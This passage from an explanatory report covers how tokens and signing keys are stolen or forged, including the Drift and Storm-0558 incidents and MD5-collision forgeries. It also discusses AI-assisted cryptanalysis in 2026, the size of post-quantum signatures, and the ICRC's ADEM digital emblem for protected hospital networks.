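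Someone who finds only the token in a log file fails at the last step. The same method would have made Moltbook's leak much less serious, because the site would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to sign. But outsiders could also change Moltbook's database, so an attacker could still have taken over an account by replacing the agent's public key with their own.

The agent's private key also needs better protection than the token. If Drift had kept both in ordinary files on the same server, thieves who copied one could have copied the other. Special hardware could have stopped thieves from copying the private key, although an intruder still inside the server might have used it there.

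Binding does not stop someone who has the issuer's signing key from forging tokens, because the forger can generate a key pair, put its fingerprint in the forged token and pass all the checks. The Board points out that investigators spent a lot of time on the theory that someone had stolen and reused genuine tokens, which binding would have ruled out, but it does not claim that bound tokens would have kept Storm-0558 out. Binding might have helped in 2021, when the same group captured a token from an engineer's compromised device and used it to enter Microsoft's network, but only if the private key on that device had been out of the group's reach.

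### Protecting and replacing signing keys

An issuer can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a signing device like DigiNotar's that does not release the key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft of the NIST guidance, required such modules for US government systems in the highest risk category. Systems in the middle category could use other protected hardware, and only low-risk systems could rely on software alone. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that it also covers access by automated services.

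Storing a signing key in a hardware module prevents a thief from copying it. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar can still use the module, but only while connected, so expelling them ends the forgery. The Board accepts that traditional modules may be impractical for some very large services and asks those services to isolate their keys in other ways. Hardware modules do little to protect bearer tokens because a program has to send out the token every time it uses one.

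Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how long a stolen key is useful. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests monthly rotation as an example. If an issuer replaces its signing key every 30 days and its tokens last an hour, verifiers have to accept the old key for an hour after each change so that the last genuine tokens keep working. A thief who steals the key on its first day can then use it for 30 days and an hour, and one who steals it at a random moment has about 15 days on average. Microsoft's key still worked after about seven years. If the intruders got it in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have made it useless long before they used it in 2023.

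The issuer must also make verifiers drop the old key. Microsoft's identity system had stopped signing with the 2016 key, but its mail servers still accepted it. Wes warns that a customer's own application may keep accepting an old key because it has stored a copy. Rotation can also cause outages, as it did at Microsoft, when a system doesn't receive the new key in time. Automating rotation reduces that risk and removes the temptation to stop rotating keys.

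Issuers can also limit the damage a stolen key can do. Oracle's cloud service requires a separate key pair for each customer, so one customer's stolen key can't be used against the others. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them and looks them up when someone presents them. A forged token fails because it has no entry, even if its signature is valid. DigiNotar did much the same when it began reporting as revoked any certificate missing from its records. However, the lookup needs access to the issuer's database, and the Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system. An AI agent that deals with many companies would often use such services.

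### Short-lived credentials and SPIFFE

The Drift tokens were valuable partly because they kept working without a person present. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that asking for a new login is often impossible when the user is a program. They suggest that services consider other evidence, such as whether the request comes from an approved network and whether the program is behaving as expected. The Drift thieves made some of their connections through Tor, which hides a user's location, so limiting Drift's tokens to Salesloft's IP addresses would have blocked at least those connections.

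Another approach is to give programs credentials so short-lived that they are hardly worth stealing. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for doing this. It gives each running program (a "workload") its own name and a credential to prove it. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE among the standards NIST may adapt for AI agents.

Suppose the hospital uses SPIFFE for its booking agent. Its administrators first record how to recognise the agent, for instance by its server, its system account and a fingerprint of its software. When the agent starts, it requests a credential from a small program on the same server, without presenting a password. The program identifies the calling process through the operating system and checks it against the administrators' record. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate with its name. In SPIRE,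 a widely used free implementation of SPIFFE, the certificate lasts an hour by default, and the software replaces it about halfway through.

This removes the long-lived secret from the configuration file, where thieves often find it. A thief who copies an hour-long credential at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average. If the software replaces each credential halfway through its life, the one in use always has at least half an hour left, and the average rises to about 45 minutes. If Drift's connections had used hour-long credentials with no refresh tokens, any the intruders copied by June would have expired well before August, and they would have needed continuing access to Salesloft's systems to get more.

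SPIFFE can also issue signed bearer tokens for services that can't handle certificates. Tokens from SPIRE last five minutes by default, but anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

An intruder can request new credentials for as long as they control the server, and a hijacked agent keeps receiving its renewals on schedule. SPIFFE also relies on an issuer's signing key, and anyone who stole it could forge identities for every workload it covers, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens to access mailboxes. SPIFFE works most easily within one organisation. The hospital and the pharmacy can agree in advance to exchange public keys and accept each other's workloads, but an agent that visits thousands of unfamiliar services cannot expect all of them to have made such an agreement.

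### Logs that reveal misuse

The State Department could write its rule only because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access. The Commerce Department had not bought that licence. On 23 June, Microsoft told Commerce about the intrusion and then switched on the better logs, which covered only activity from then on. Microsoft initially said the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had had access since 6 June. The British victims had no enhanced logs either.

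CISA's reconstruction suggested that the intruders could not have read the mail without leaving entries in that log. A forged token can pass a signature check, but the mail server still records what the token's holder opens. The Drift thieves deleted the jobs they had used to query Salesforce, but Larsen and colleagues found the logs intact.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also recommends that the logs link every token to the login that produced it. A forged token would have no such login, which could expose the forgery even when the activity looked normal.

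Few organisations that had the mailbox log studied it closely, because it was so large, and the Board doubts that smaller organisations could. The State Department's rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. An AI agent's normal behaviour may be harder to define than a mail program's, since the same agent might read two messages one day and search an entire mailbox the next, depending on what its user asked. A rule strict enough to catch a thief using that agent's token could raise many more false alarms than "Big Yellow Taxi" did.

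## Weakened signature algorithms: forged certificates and the findings of 2026

The intruders who read US officials' email used a copy of Microsoft's signing key. A forger who finds a flaw in the signature scheme itself doesn't need to steal a key, so locking the key in a hardware module doesn't stop them. Every signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that should be too hard to solve in practice, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Most also rely on a hash function, which reduces the message to a short fingerprint.

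### What a hash collision allows

In the earlier example with small numbers, a message with the fingerprint 4 had the signature 16. That signature is also valid for any other message with the fingerprint 4. Two messages with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than fingerprints, but a good hash function makes them impractical to find.

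A forger who can find collisions prepares two documents with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful. The issuer signs the harmless one, and the forger copies the signature onto the other. This can work even if the issuer guards its key and checks the applicant properly, because the issuer never sees the harmful document.

Finding any two messages with the same fingerprint is much easier than finding one that matches a message someone else has already signed. If there were only 365 possible fingerprints, 23 random messages would give a better than even chance that two of them matched, but it would take 253 to have the same chance of matching one particular message. MD5, a hash function published in 1992, has 2^128 possible fingerprints. Finding a matching pair by trial and error should take about 2^64 attempts, and matching a given message about 2^128. Flaws in MD5 have made it easy to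 find a matching pair, but matching a given message is still impractical.

### The rogue certificate authority of 2008

The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented the first full MD5 collisions in August 2004, but some certificate authorities went on using MD5. In December 2008 seven researchers, including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens, showed that attackers could therefore forge certificates. They bought an ordinary website certificate from an authority called RapidSSL after preparing a second certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint. The second one identified its holder as a certificate authority, so anyone with its private key could have signed a certificate for any website, and browsers would have accepted it.

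The calculation took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The researchers gave the rogue certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that it would be useless if stolen. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing new RapidSSL certificates with MD5 on the day of the announcement.

As in the DigiNotar case, buying from a more careful authority would not have protected a bank. The researchers collected about 30,000 website certificates and found that about 9,000 used MD5, 97% of them from RapidSSL. One company's delay therefore exposed nearly every website. Authorities now put an unpredictable number in each certificate, which makes such forgery much harder because the forger has to know in advance exactly what the issuer will sign.

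### Flame's forged Microsoft signature

Flame was spyware that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. An infected computer could pose as Microsoft's update service to others on the same network and offer them Flame as a Windows update. Windows installed it because its signature led back to Microsoft.

Flame's makers exploited a minor Microsoft system that issued certificates to businesses for activating remote-desktop licences. The system still used MD5, and its certificates were linked to one of Microsoft's root keys. The attackers used an MD5 collision to turn a licensing certificate into one that recent versions of Windows accepted for signing software. Microsoft blocked the certificates behind the forgery on 3 June 2012.

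Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished form of collision attack. Someone had developed the attack privately and used it in secret, probably for about two years, given that the certificate dated from February 2010.

Hans Dobbertin reported a flaw in part of MD5's design in 1996, 12 years before the RapidSSL demonstration and 16 before the discovery of Flame. Better hash functions were available throughout that time, but Microsoft did not widely block MD5 website certificates in Windows until 2014. In 2024, researchers used MD5 collisions to defeat RADIUS, a protocol that many networks use to decide who may log in.

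### Attacks on RSA and HAWK in 2026

A signature scheme can also weaken as computers get faster and methods improve. *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, September 2026) describes recovering the private keys of E-Certify, a long-defunct Canadian authority whose certificates the Netscape browser trusted from 1999 to 2002. The keys were 512 bits long, and a desktop computer was enough to factor them. The largest factored RSA number McPherrin knew of was 862 bits long. Websites abandoned 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago and now use keys of at least 2,048 bits.

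Older systems may still accept 1,024-bit keys, which became less safe twice that autumn. Researchers forged signatures for such keys without recovering the private key, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). The technique also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, though it is practical only against 1,024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two more ways to make 1,024-bit keys easier to attack. One reduces the computation needed to forge signatures, and the other reduces the computation needed to factor the number behind a key (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure against both.

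AI has also found a weakness in a newer signature scheme. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other common schemes, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate replacement. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours on a design that experts had reviewed for two years. For the smallest test version, it cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

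No working system depended on HAWK, so the discovery came at a good time. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), says that AI codebreaking in general has also come at a good time, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and the schemes that survive AI codebreaking will deserve more confidence.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, announced with two other government bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) followed three days later. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code would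 not remove them.

The companies have not named the algorithms, described their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. It is not public whether an attacker could use the weaknesses to forge signatures, read encrypted messages or both, or how much computing that would take. Outsiders have published guesses about the algorithms, but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed any.

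The companies say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot check either statement while the details are secret, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports part of the account. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and declined to say whether it involved quantum computers.

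The case for secrecy is that publishing the weaknesses would help forgers before anyone could replace the algorithms, but secrecy prevents organisations from working out which systems to fix first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline, and asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, but Flame shows that a private attack can stay hidden for years. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that rival laboratories could make the same discoveries.

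Separate research has caused some confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". The NCSC judged that the work did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Soghoian notes that NIST also expressed confidence in its standards on 3 December, but apparently in response to this published work, not the undisclosed findings.

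### New advice and migration dates

The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also told them to remove several algorithms not approved for those systems, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Where operators cannot yet upgrade, it suggested stronger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NCSC urged organisations to act quickly but kept its existing timetable.

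| Who | What has to move | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones finished earlier | First half of 2027 |
| US, under a June 2026 executive order | High-value and high-impact systems | 2030 for encryption keys, 2031 for signatures |
| US government agencies | All remaining systems | 2035 |
| UK, under NCSC guidance | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

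Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now. NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, so some of the other dates may also change.

The US deadline for signatures is probably later because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption, whereas a forger cannot go back and fool a check that has already taken place. Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption. That keeps the contents private but doesn't by itself show who is at the other end.

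### The size of post-quantum signatures

Many systems for AI agents use Ed25519, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, partly because its signatures are small. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard that NIST published in 2024, produces much larger ones. An agent that signs every web request usually sends the signature as base64 text, which uses four characters for every three bytes.

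| Scheme | Signature | As base64 text | Public key | Signature text for a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 88 characters | 32 bytes | 88 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest version) | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters | 1,312 bytes | 3.2 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 10,476 characters | 32 bytes | 10.5 GB |

A three-kilobyte signature adds little to a page with two megabytes of pictures, but signatures could be most of the traffic for an agent that sends thousands of short requests. Compression doesn't help, because signatures look random and each request has a new one.

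Size limits may cause more trouble than bandwidth. Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server, by default rejects requests whose headers (the lines before the content) total more than 8,192 bytes. One ML-DSA-44 signature fits, at 3,228 characters in base64, but sending a certificate too adds at least a public key and the issuer's signature, which take another 4,976. That makes 8,204, before counting any names, dates or other headers. Administrators can raise the limit, but an agent can't make every site it visits do so.

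SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions, so it would be a useful fallback if someone found a serious weakness in lattice-based schemes. But its signature alone would exceed Tomcat's limit. To reduce the overhead, the agent could sign once at the start of a session and agree with the service on a shared secret for authenticating later requests. Both sides could then produce valid messages, however, so the service could not use them to prove to anyone else what the agent had asked for.

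### Replacing an algorithm

The NSA also wants organisations to be able to swap algorithms easily, as Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise treats this ability as part of the migration. The main standards behind agent identity allow it to different degrees:

- HTTP Message Signatures, the standard for signing web requests, can name the algorithm and has a public registry to which new ones can be added. Its original list from 2024 has no post-quantum signature scheme.
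- JSON Web Signature, used in signed agent cards and in DPoP's proofs, also names the algorithm in each signed object and has an expandable registry.
- Certificates, including those that SPIFFE issues to programs, have a field for the algorithm, and internet standards already define how to use ML-DSA in them. SPIFFE's signed tokens are more restricted, because their specification has permitted only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

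Being able to replace a signature algorithm doesn't protect anyone until verifiers reject the old one. Certificates could use a better hash function than MD5 long before 2008, but that year's forgery worked because browsers still accepted MD5. If a pharmacy accepts either Ed25519 or ML-DSA signatures from the hospital's agent, a forger needs to break only the weaker one. Requiring both signatures on every order would force the forger to break both, and the extra Ed25519 signature adds only 64 bytes.

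Letting a message specify the algorithm used to verify it is also risky. In 2015 a researcher reported that several software libraries accepted forged tokens labelled as using no signature algorithm. The verifier should therefore keep its own list of acceptable algorithms and tie each public key to one of them.

### Why old signed records become doubtful

A signature on a web request matters for a few seconds, but a signed payment approval or delegation may be needed to settle a dispute years later. If its algorithm has failed by then, a forger could produce a new approval and date it 2026. In the same way, McPherrin could now sign a certificate in E-Certify's name and date it 1999, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The person who gave a genuine approval could also disown it by claiming it was forged.

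An organisation can protect a genuine record by having an independent service timestamp it with a stronger algorithm while the old signature is still reliable. A later forgery would lack that timestamp. A public log like those for website certificates can serve the same purpose, as long as its own hash function and signatures remain sound. The organisation has to act before a forger can exploit the old algorithm, and the secrecy around the 2026 findings makes it hard to judge how much time is left.

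## The Red Cross digital emblem: signing protected status

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that helps victims of war, is planning a digital emblem. The emblem is a signed status marker for the servers and networks of hospitals and relief organisations, which the law of war protects. The ICRC wants attackers to check for it before they break into a computer, much as a browser checks a website's certificate before opening a page. Several national Red Cross societies have tested a prototype, but no treaty recognises the emblem yet.

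### Protective emblems and perfidy

Armies have marked their medical services with a red cross on a white ground since 1864, and treaties later added the red crescent and the red crystal. *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2024) explains that the emblems can show either that someone belongs to the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, or that a person, vehicle or building has an exclusively medical role and must not be attacked. The second, protective use requires permission from a competent authority, normally a state.

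The protection comes from the law, which covers a hospital even if it has no cross on its roof and doesn't cover an ammunition store that has one. The emblem makes the protection visible from a distance, but this is useful only if soldiers trust it. Each ambulance found carrying ammunition weakens that trust and makes other ambulances less safe, so the law forbids false use of the emblem.

The most serious kind of false use is perfidy. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines it as leading an enemy to believe that the law requires them to give protection, or entitles them to receive it, with the intent to betray that confidence. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Soldiers who drive up to a checkpoint in a marked ambulance and open fire commit perfidy. Camouflage and decoys are legal, because they don't exploit the enemy's respect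 for the law.

The protocol also bans improper use of the emblem even when nobody gets hurt. An army that painted a red cross on its ammunition store to keep bombers away would break that rule, even if it didn't commit perfidy in the strict sense. Showing a hospital's digital emblem on a military server would be a similar abuse. These rules apply to the parties to a conflict, so a criminal who poses as the Red Cross to steal donations in peacetime commits ordinary fraud.

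The law already protects medical computers. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, write that a party to a conflict breaks the law if it deletes or encrypts patient records, interferes with medical equipment or compromises the ICRC's databases. But the ICRC's *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (2024) points out that nothing marks this protection in cyberspace. A military hacker who finds a server at an IP address may have no way of knowing that a blood bank depends on it.

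### Copying and undetectable checks

In 2020 the ICRC asked the Centre for Cyber Trust, run by ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to propose a digital emblem. Linker and Basin (2021), who worked on the ETH proposal, asked how to limit the emblem's use to legitimate parties. A picture of a red cross would not do this, because any server could show a copy.

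Anyone can paint a red cross on a roof, but the enemy can watch who enters and leaves the building, and witnesses can photograph misuse. Misuse is harder to spot online, where a military server and a hospital server may look the same from outside. Signing an image of the emblem would not be enough, because an impostor could copy the signature along with the image.

Military hackers must also be able to check for the emblem without alerting the target. Those who check are planning to attack systems without one, and they won't check if doing so gives them away. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements, that malicious parties could use the emblem as an intrusion detection system if checks were detectable. For example, an army could put an emblem on its own servers and watch who checked for it.

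This requirement rules out a common defence against copying, the fresh signature on every request that defeated replay in the hospital and pharmacy example. An attacker could get a fresh signature by sending the hospital's server a random number to sign, but the request would reveal the attacker's presence. Linker's 2024 problem statement therefore calls for servers to send out their emblems without being asked. The emblem has to be a ready-made statement that anyone can obtain, so its designers have to make copies useless in some other way.

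### How ADEM works

According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC settled on ETH's proposal, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), after nearly four years of consultations. Linker (2026) sets out a January draft of the design in *ADEM Core Specification*.

In ADEM, an emblem is a short signed statement that certain internet addresses are protected. A hospital signs its emblem with its own key. If an army copies the emblem to a command server, the emblem still lists the hospital's address, so a verifier can see that it doesn't apply to the command server. Changing the address would invalidate the signature.

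Anyone can sign a statement that their own server belongs to a hospital, so the hospital also needs an endorsement. In an endorsement, an authority such as a state signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. An endorsement is therefore both an identity marker and a status marker. The authority can restrict it to certain addresses, limit how long the hospital's emblems remain valid, and decide whether the hospital may endorse further keys, such as one for each department.

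The key that an authority endorses is called a root key. ADEM requires each organisation to commit publicly to its root keys, using the web's existing certificates and logs:

1. The hospital's software computes a hash of the root key, which comes to 52 letters and digits.
2. The hospital gets an ordinary website certificate for two special addresses under its own domain name. One of them contains the hash.
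3. The certificate goes into the public certificate logs, and the hash goes with it.
4. A verifier confirms that the certificate is in the logs and that the hash matches the key.

Neither the hospital nor the states that endorse it can secretly show different root keys to different armies, or later deny having used one. If investigators find a valid emblem on a missile-control server, the signatures and the logs show which organisation issued it and which authority vouched for that organisation.

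The verifier must also check that the website certificate has not been revoked. Linker recommends the revocation lists that browser makers distribute in advance, which avoid the privacy leak of an online status query.

### A sample emblem

The January draft includes a sample emblem with the following content. (The original gives its times in seconds since the start of 1970.)

| Item | Value in the sample |
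|---|---|
| Protected asset | One numeric internet address, 2001:0db8:582:ae33::29 |
| Organisation | example.com, a placeholder |
| Purpose | Protective |
| Permitted channel | ICMP, the network's control messages |
| Valid from | 5 January 2023, 10:55:37 UTC |
| Expires | 5 February 2023, 09:55:32 UTC |
| Signature scheme | ES512, which uses elliptic curves |

Suppose a military hacker's software comes across the computer at this address on 20 January 2023. It receives the emblem and checks that the listed address matches the one it contacted. It then checks the dates and the signature, and looks for endorsements of the key. The same emblem would no longer be valid on 6 February.

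The sample emblem lasts about 31 days, long enough for a hospital to give up the address and an army to start using it for a military server. Fainchtein and colleagues note that someone could go on showing an emblem after its owner had removed it. If the address changed hands at a random moment in that period, the old emblem would mark the wrong computer for about 15 days on average. A shorter lifetime would reduce the risk, but a hospital in a war zone might lose power or its connection just when it needed to sign a new emblem. An authority could still put a seven-day cap in its endorsement, which would make the sample invalid.

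The sample also lacks the version number that the draft requires in every emblem. Its signature scheme is not post-quantum, though the format allows other schemes.

### From UNSIGNED to ENDORSED-TRUSTED

An ADEM check has eight possible results, which the draft ranks from weakest to strongest, whereas a web browser either accepts a certificate or shows a warning. A trusted key here is one that the verifier had decided to trust before the check.

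| Result | What the verifier has found |
|---|---|
| UNSIGNED | The emblem has no signature. |
| INVALID | A check failed, for example because a signature was wrong. |
| SIGNED-UNTRUSTED | The signatures are correct, but none comes from a trusted key. |
| SIGNED-TRUSTED | The signatures are correct, and one comes from a trusted key. |
| ORGANIZATIONAL-UNTRUSTED | The emblem also names an organisation whose root key is in the public logs, but that key is not a trusted one. |
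| ORGANIZATIONAL-TRUSTED | The organisation's logged root key is a trusted one. |
| ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED | Another organisation has also endorsed the root key, but not with a trusted key. |
| ENDORSED-TRUSTED | Another organisation has endorsed the root key with a trusted key. |

A check can produce two results at once. If an army trusts a hospital's root key but not the state that endorsed it, its software reports ORGANIZATIONAL-TRUSTED and ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED.

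The difference between trusted and untrusted matters if a certificate authority fails as DigiNotar did. An intruder who obtained false website certificates could commit a false root key in a hospital's name, and a second in a state's name to endorse the first. Verification would then return ENDORSED-UNTRUSTED, and the logs would contain the evidence. An army that had obtained the state's real key directly would not get ENDORSED-TRUSTED when it checked the false emblem.

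The two SIGNED results are for emergencies, when a hospital can share its public key but can't set up the rest. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that is only SIGNED-UNTRUSTED and suggests confirming the key another way. But under another rule in the draft, any result except INVALID, even UNSIGNED, marks the address as protected. A painted cross has no signature either, but the draft doesn't make clear what an army should do about an unsigned digital emblem, which anyone could have typed.

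The draft also contradicts itself about how to treat failed endorsements. Suppose a hospital's only endorsement from its state expired last night and everything else is valid. The draft's numbered steps produce INVALID, but the explanation below them treats the emblem as an ORGANIZATIONAL one. Two armies writing software from the same draft could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same hospital, so the standard will have to settle this.

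### Why no single authority is trusted by all

The law of war leaves each state to decide who may use the emblem under its authority, and the ICRC wants the digital version to work the same way. D'Cunha and Vignati write that no international body will authorise individual uses. A central issuer would need the trust of both sides in every war and be an obvious target for pressure and intrusion.

A careless or corrupt authority in ADEM can mislead only those who chose to trust it, whereas on the web one bad authority endangers every site, as the DigiNotar case showed.

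The verifier has to make that choice, however, and Linker gives no fixed rule for it. Military units could use the keys of their own state and its allies, and others might accept keys authenticated only through the web's certificate system. But an army mostly attacks its enemy's computers, and the enemy's hospitals will usually have endorsements from the enemy's government. The army can obtain that government's real key and still suspect the government of marking military servers as protected.

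Endorsements from several authorities could help. A hospital might ask a neutral country as well as its own government for an endorsement, and ADEM reports every organisation whose endorsement passed verification. But the neutral country would need a way to find out what the hospital's server does, and would risk its own reputation if it were wrong. Linker suggests in a problem statement that verifiers also watch how a marked computer behaves and judge whether the emblem is plausible.

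### The security analysis

Linker and Basin published ADEM in full in 2023, with formal proofs of its security. The proofs describe mathematically the system and an attacker who can interfere with network traffic, then show that certain attacks can't succeed. A proof about signatures and messages can rule out some kinds of forgery, but not a state's false statement about what a server is for. ETH Zurich's account of the work, *Digital emblem for humanitarian law in cyberspace*, therefore goes too far when it concludes that attackers cannot misuse the emblem. The problem statement accepts that software may not always be able to detect misuse.

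*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), which Basin co-wrote, deals with one such case, a dishonest administrator, who can route the traffic of unprotected computers through a protected one. Outsiders then see only the protected computer's address, which has a valid emblem. The paper proposes that the device generate a fresh emblem itself to prove its status, without relying on the administrator's software or network. That would make cheating harder, but it requires more of the device than a ready-made statement does, which could be a problem for older medical equipment.

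The ICRC also presented the design at a series of meetings with experts from medicine, the military, information technology and cybersecurity. Linker and Basin reported that the feedback supported their view that ADEM could limit attacks in practice. Vignati told ETH Zurich that ADEM met all of the ICRC's original requirements. These judgments come from the designers and the organisation that commissioned the work. However, the Digital Watch's summary of a 2023 forum, *Promoting the Digital Emblem*, records doubts about whether attackers would take the time to verify an emblem.

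### Standards, testing and treaty law

On 31 October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement adopted a resolution on digital technology in war at their joint conference. The conference had never addressed the subject before, according to its background paper (International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024)). The resolution passed by consensus, but it only encourages the ICRC to keep consulting about a digital emblem and doesn't commit any state to respecting one. A few weeks later, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, pledged its support.

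The technical work has moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's standards. Its digital emblems group began work in July 2025. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, requires it to produce three documents in strict order: a list of uses and requirements, an overall architecture, and a specification for finding and checking emblems. The group planned a last call for comments on the first document in November 2025, but it was still issuing new drafts of that document in July 2026. The latest draft expires on 7 January 2027 (IETF's *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements* (2026)).

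The group had not adopted ADEM either. The IETF's July document list included the ADEM specification only as a related draft, and the January version was due to expire on 19 July unless someone replaced it.

The group's first specification will also be narrower than ADEM. It will cover only assets with a domain name, and verifiers will find emblems through the DNS, the system that translates those names into numeric addresses. It would not cover the sample emblem, because that emblem marks only a numeric address and is sent through another channel. It would also exclude the many tablets, phones and medical devices that have no domain name.

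Looking up an emblem in the DNS sends a query, so someone running the servers that answer it might notice the check. Fainchtein and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as when the verifier can hide among enough other users. Designers must always specify who could detect a check and under what conditions.

Undetectable checks make it harder to prove a violation afterwards. Fainchtein and colleagues describe several levels of proof. A hospital could show that its emblem was available at the time of an attack, but unless it could detect the check, it could not show that the attacker had read the emblem. An attacker could therefore claim not to have seen it. Other uses of the same standard have different needs, and a diplomatic courier might want a customs officer's signed record of checking a diplomatic pouch.

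On 9 July 2026, the ICRC launched a second phase of the project at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing and refining the prototype will take several years. States would then have to write the emblem into the law of war. They could amend the technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. The Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* report on a 2025 session adds that individual states could make declarations, or the parties to a conflict could agree on the emblem between themselves.

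### Would marked hospitals become easier targets?

An emblem that software can read might help attackers find hospitals. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that "the opposite proved true". Supporters at the 2025 session replied that physical emblems carry the same risks.

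The comparison has limits. Someone looking for ambulances in 1864 had to be near the battlefield, whereas a program can check thousands of servers from another continent. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files for ransom may also prefer victims who can't wait long. But many hospitals are already easy to find because their websites carry their names.

ADEM reduces the risk by letting each organisation take its emblem down when it decides the danger outweighs the benefit, much as the ICRC's staff sometimes conceal the physical one. But every root key needs a publicly logged certificate for an address that includes the label "adem-configuration", so anyone could search the logs for that label and compile a list of participating organisations. An organisation would stay on that list after removing its emblem, although the list would not reveal which of its other computers had carried emblems.

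### Would belligerents misuse it?

The problem statement gives two examples of possible misuse: a government marking the equipment it uses to censor the internet, and a technology company marking its general infrastructure because some of its customers are hospitals. The second could easily happen by accident. ADEM's rules allow emblems only for assets used exclusively for protected purposes, but many organisations rent space on servers they share with other customers. If a hospital's domain name leads to a shared address, an emblem for that name covers everything at the address. To use the emblem properly, the hospital would first have to move to its own address.

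Gisel replies that writing the emblem into treaty law would extend the existing rules to it, including each state's duty to suppress abuse. ADEM's signatures would help show who was responsible. But the state with the duty to punish may be the one that endorsed the false emblem, in which case other states would have to be willing to act on the evidence.

Someone also has to notice when the emblem is abused. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), a paper on marking medical units for autonomous weapons, describes a drone that spares a target because the target carries an emblem. If the drone has little contact with its operators, they may never learn that it found an emblem, let alone whether the emblem was justified. An army that suspected frequent abuse would have good reason to stop its drones from checking for emblems.

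### Would attackers ignore it?

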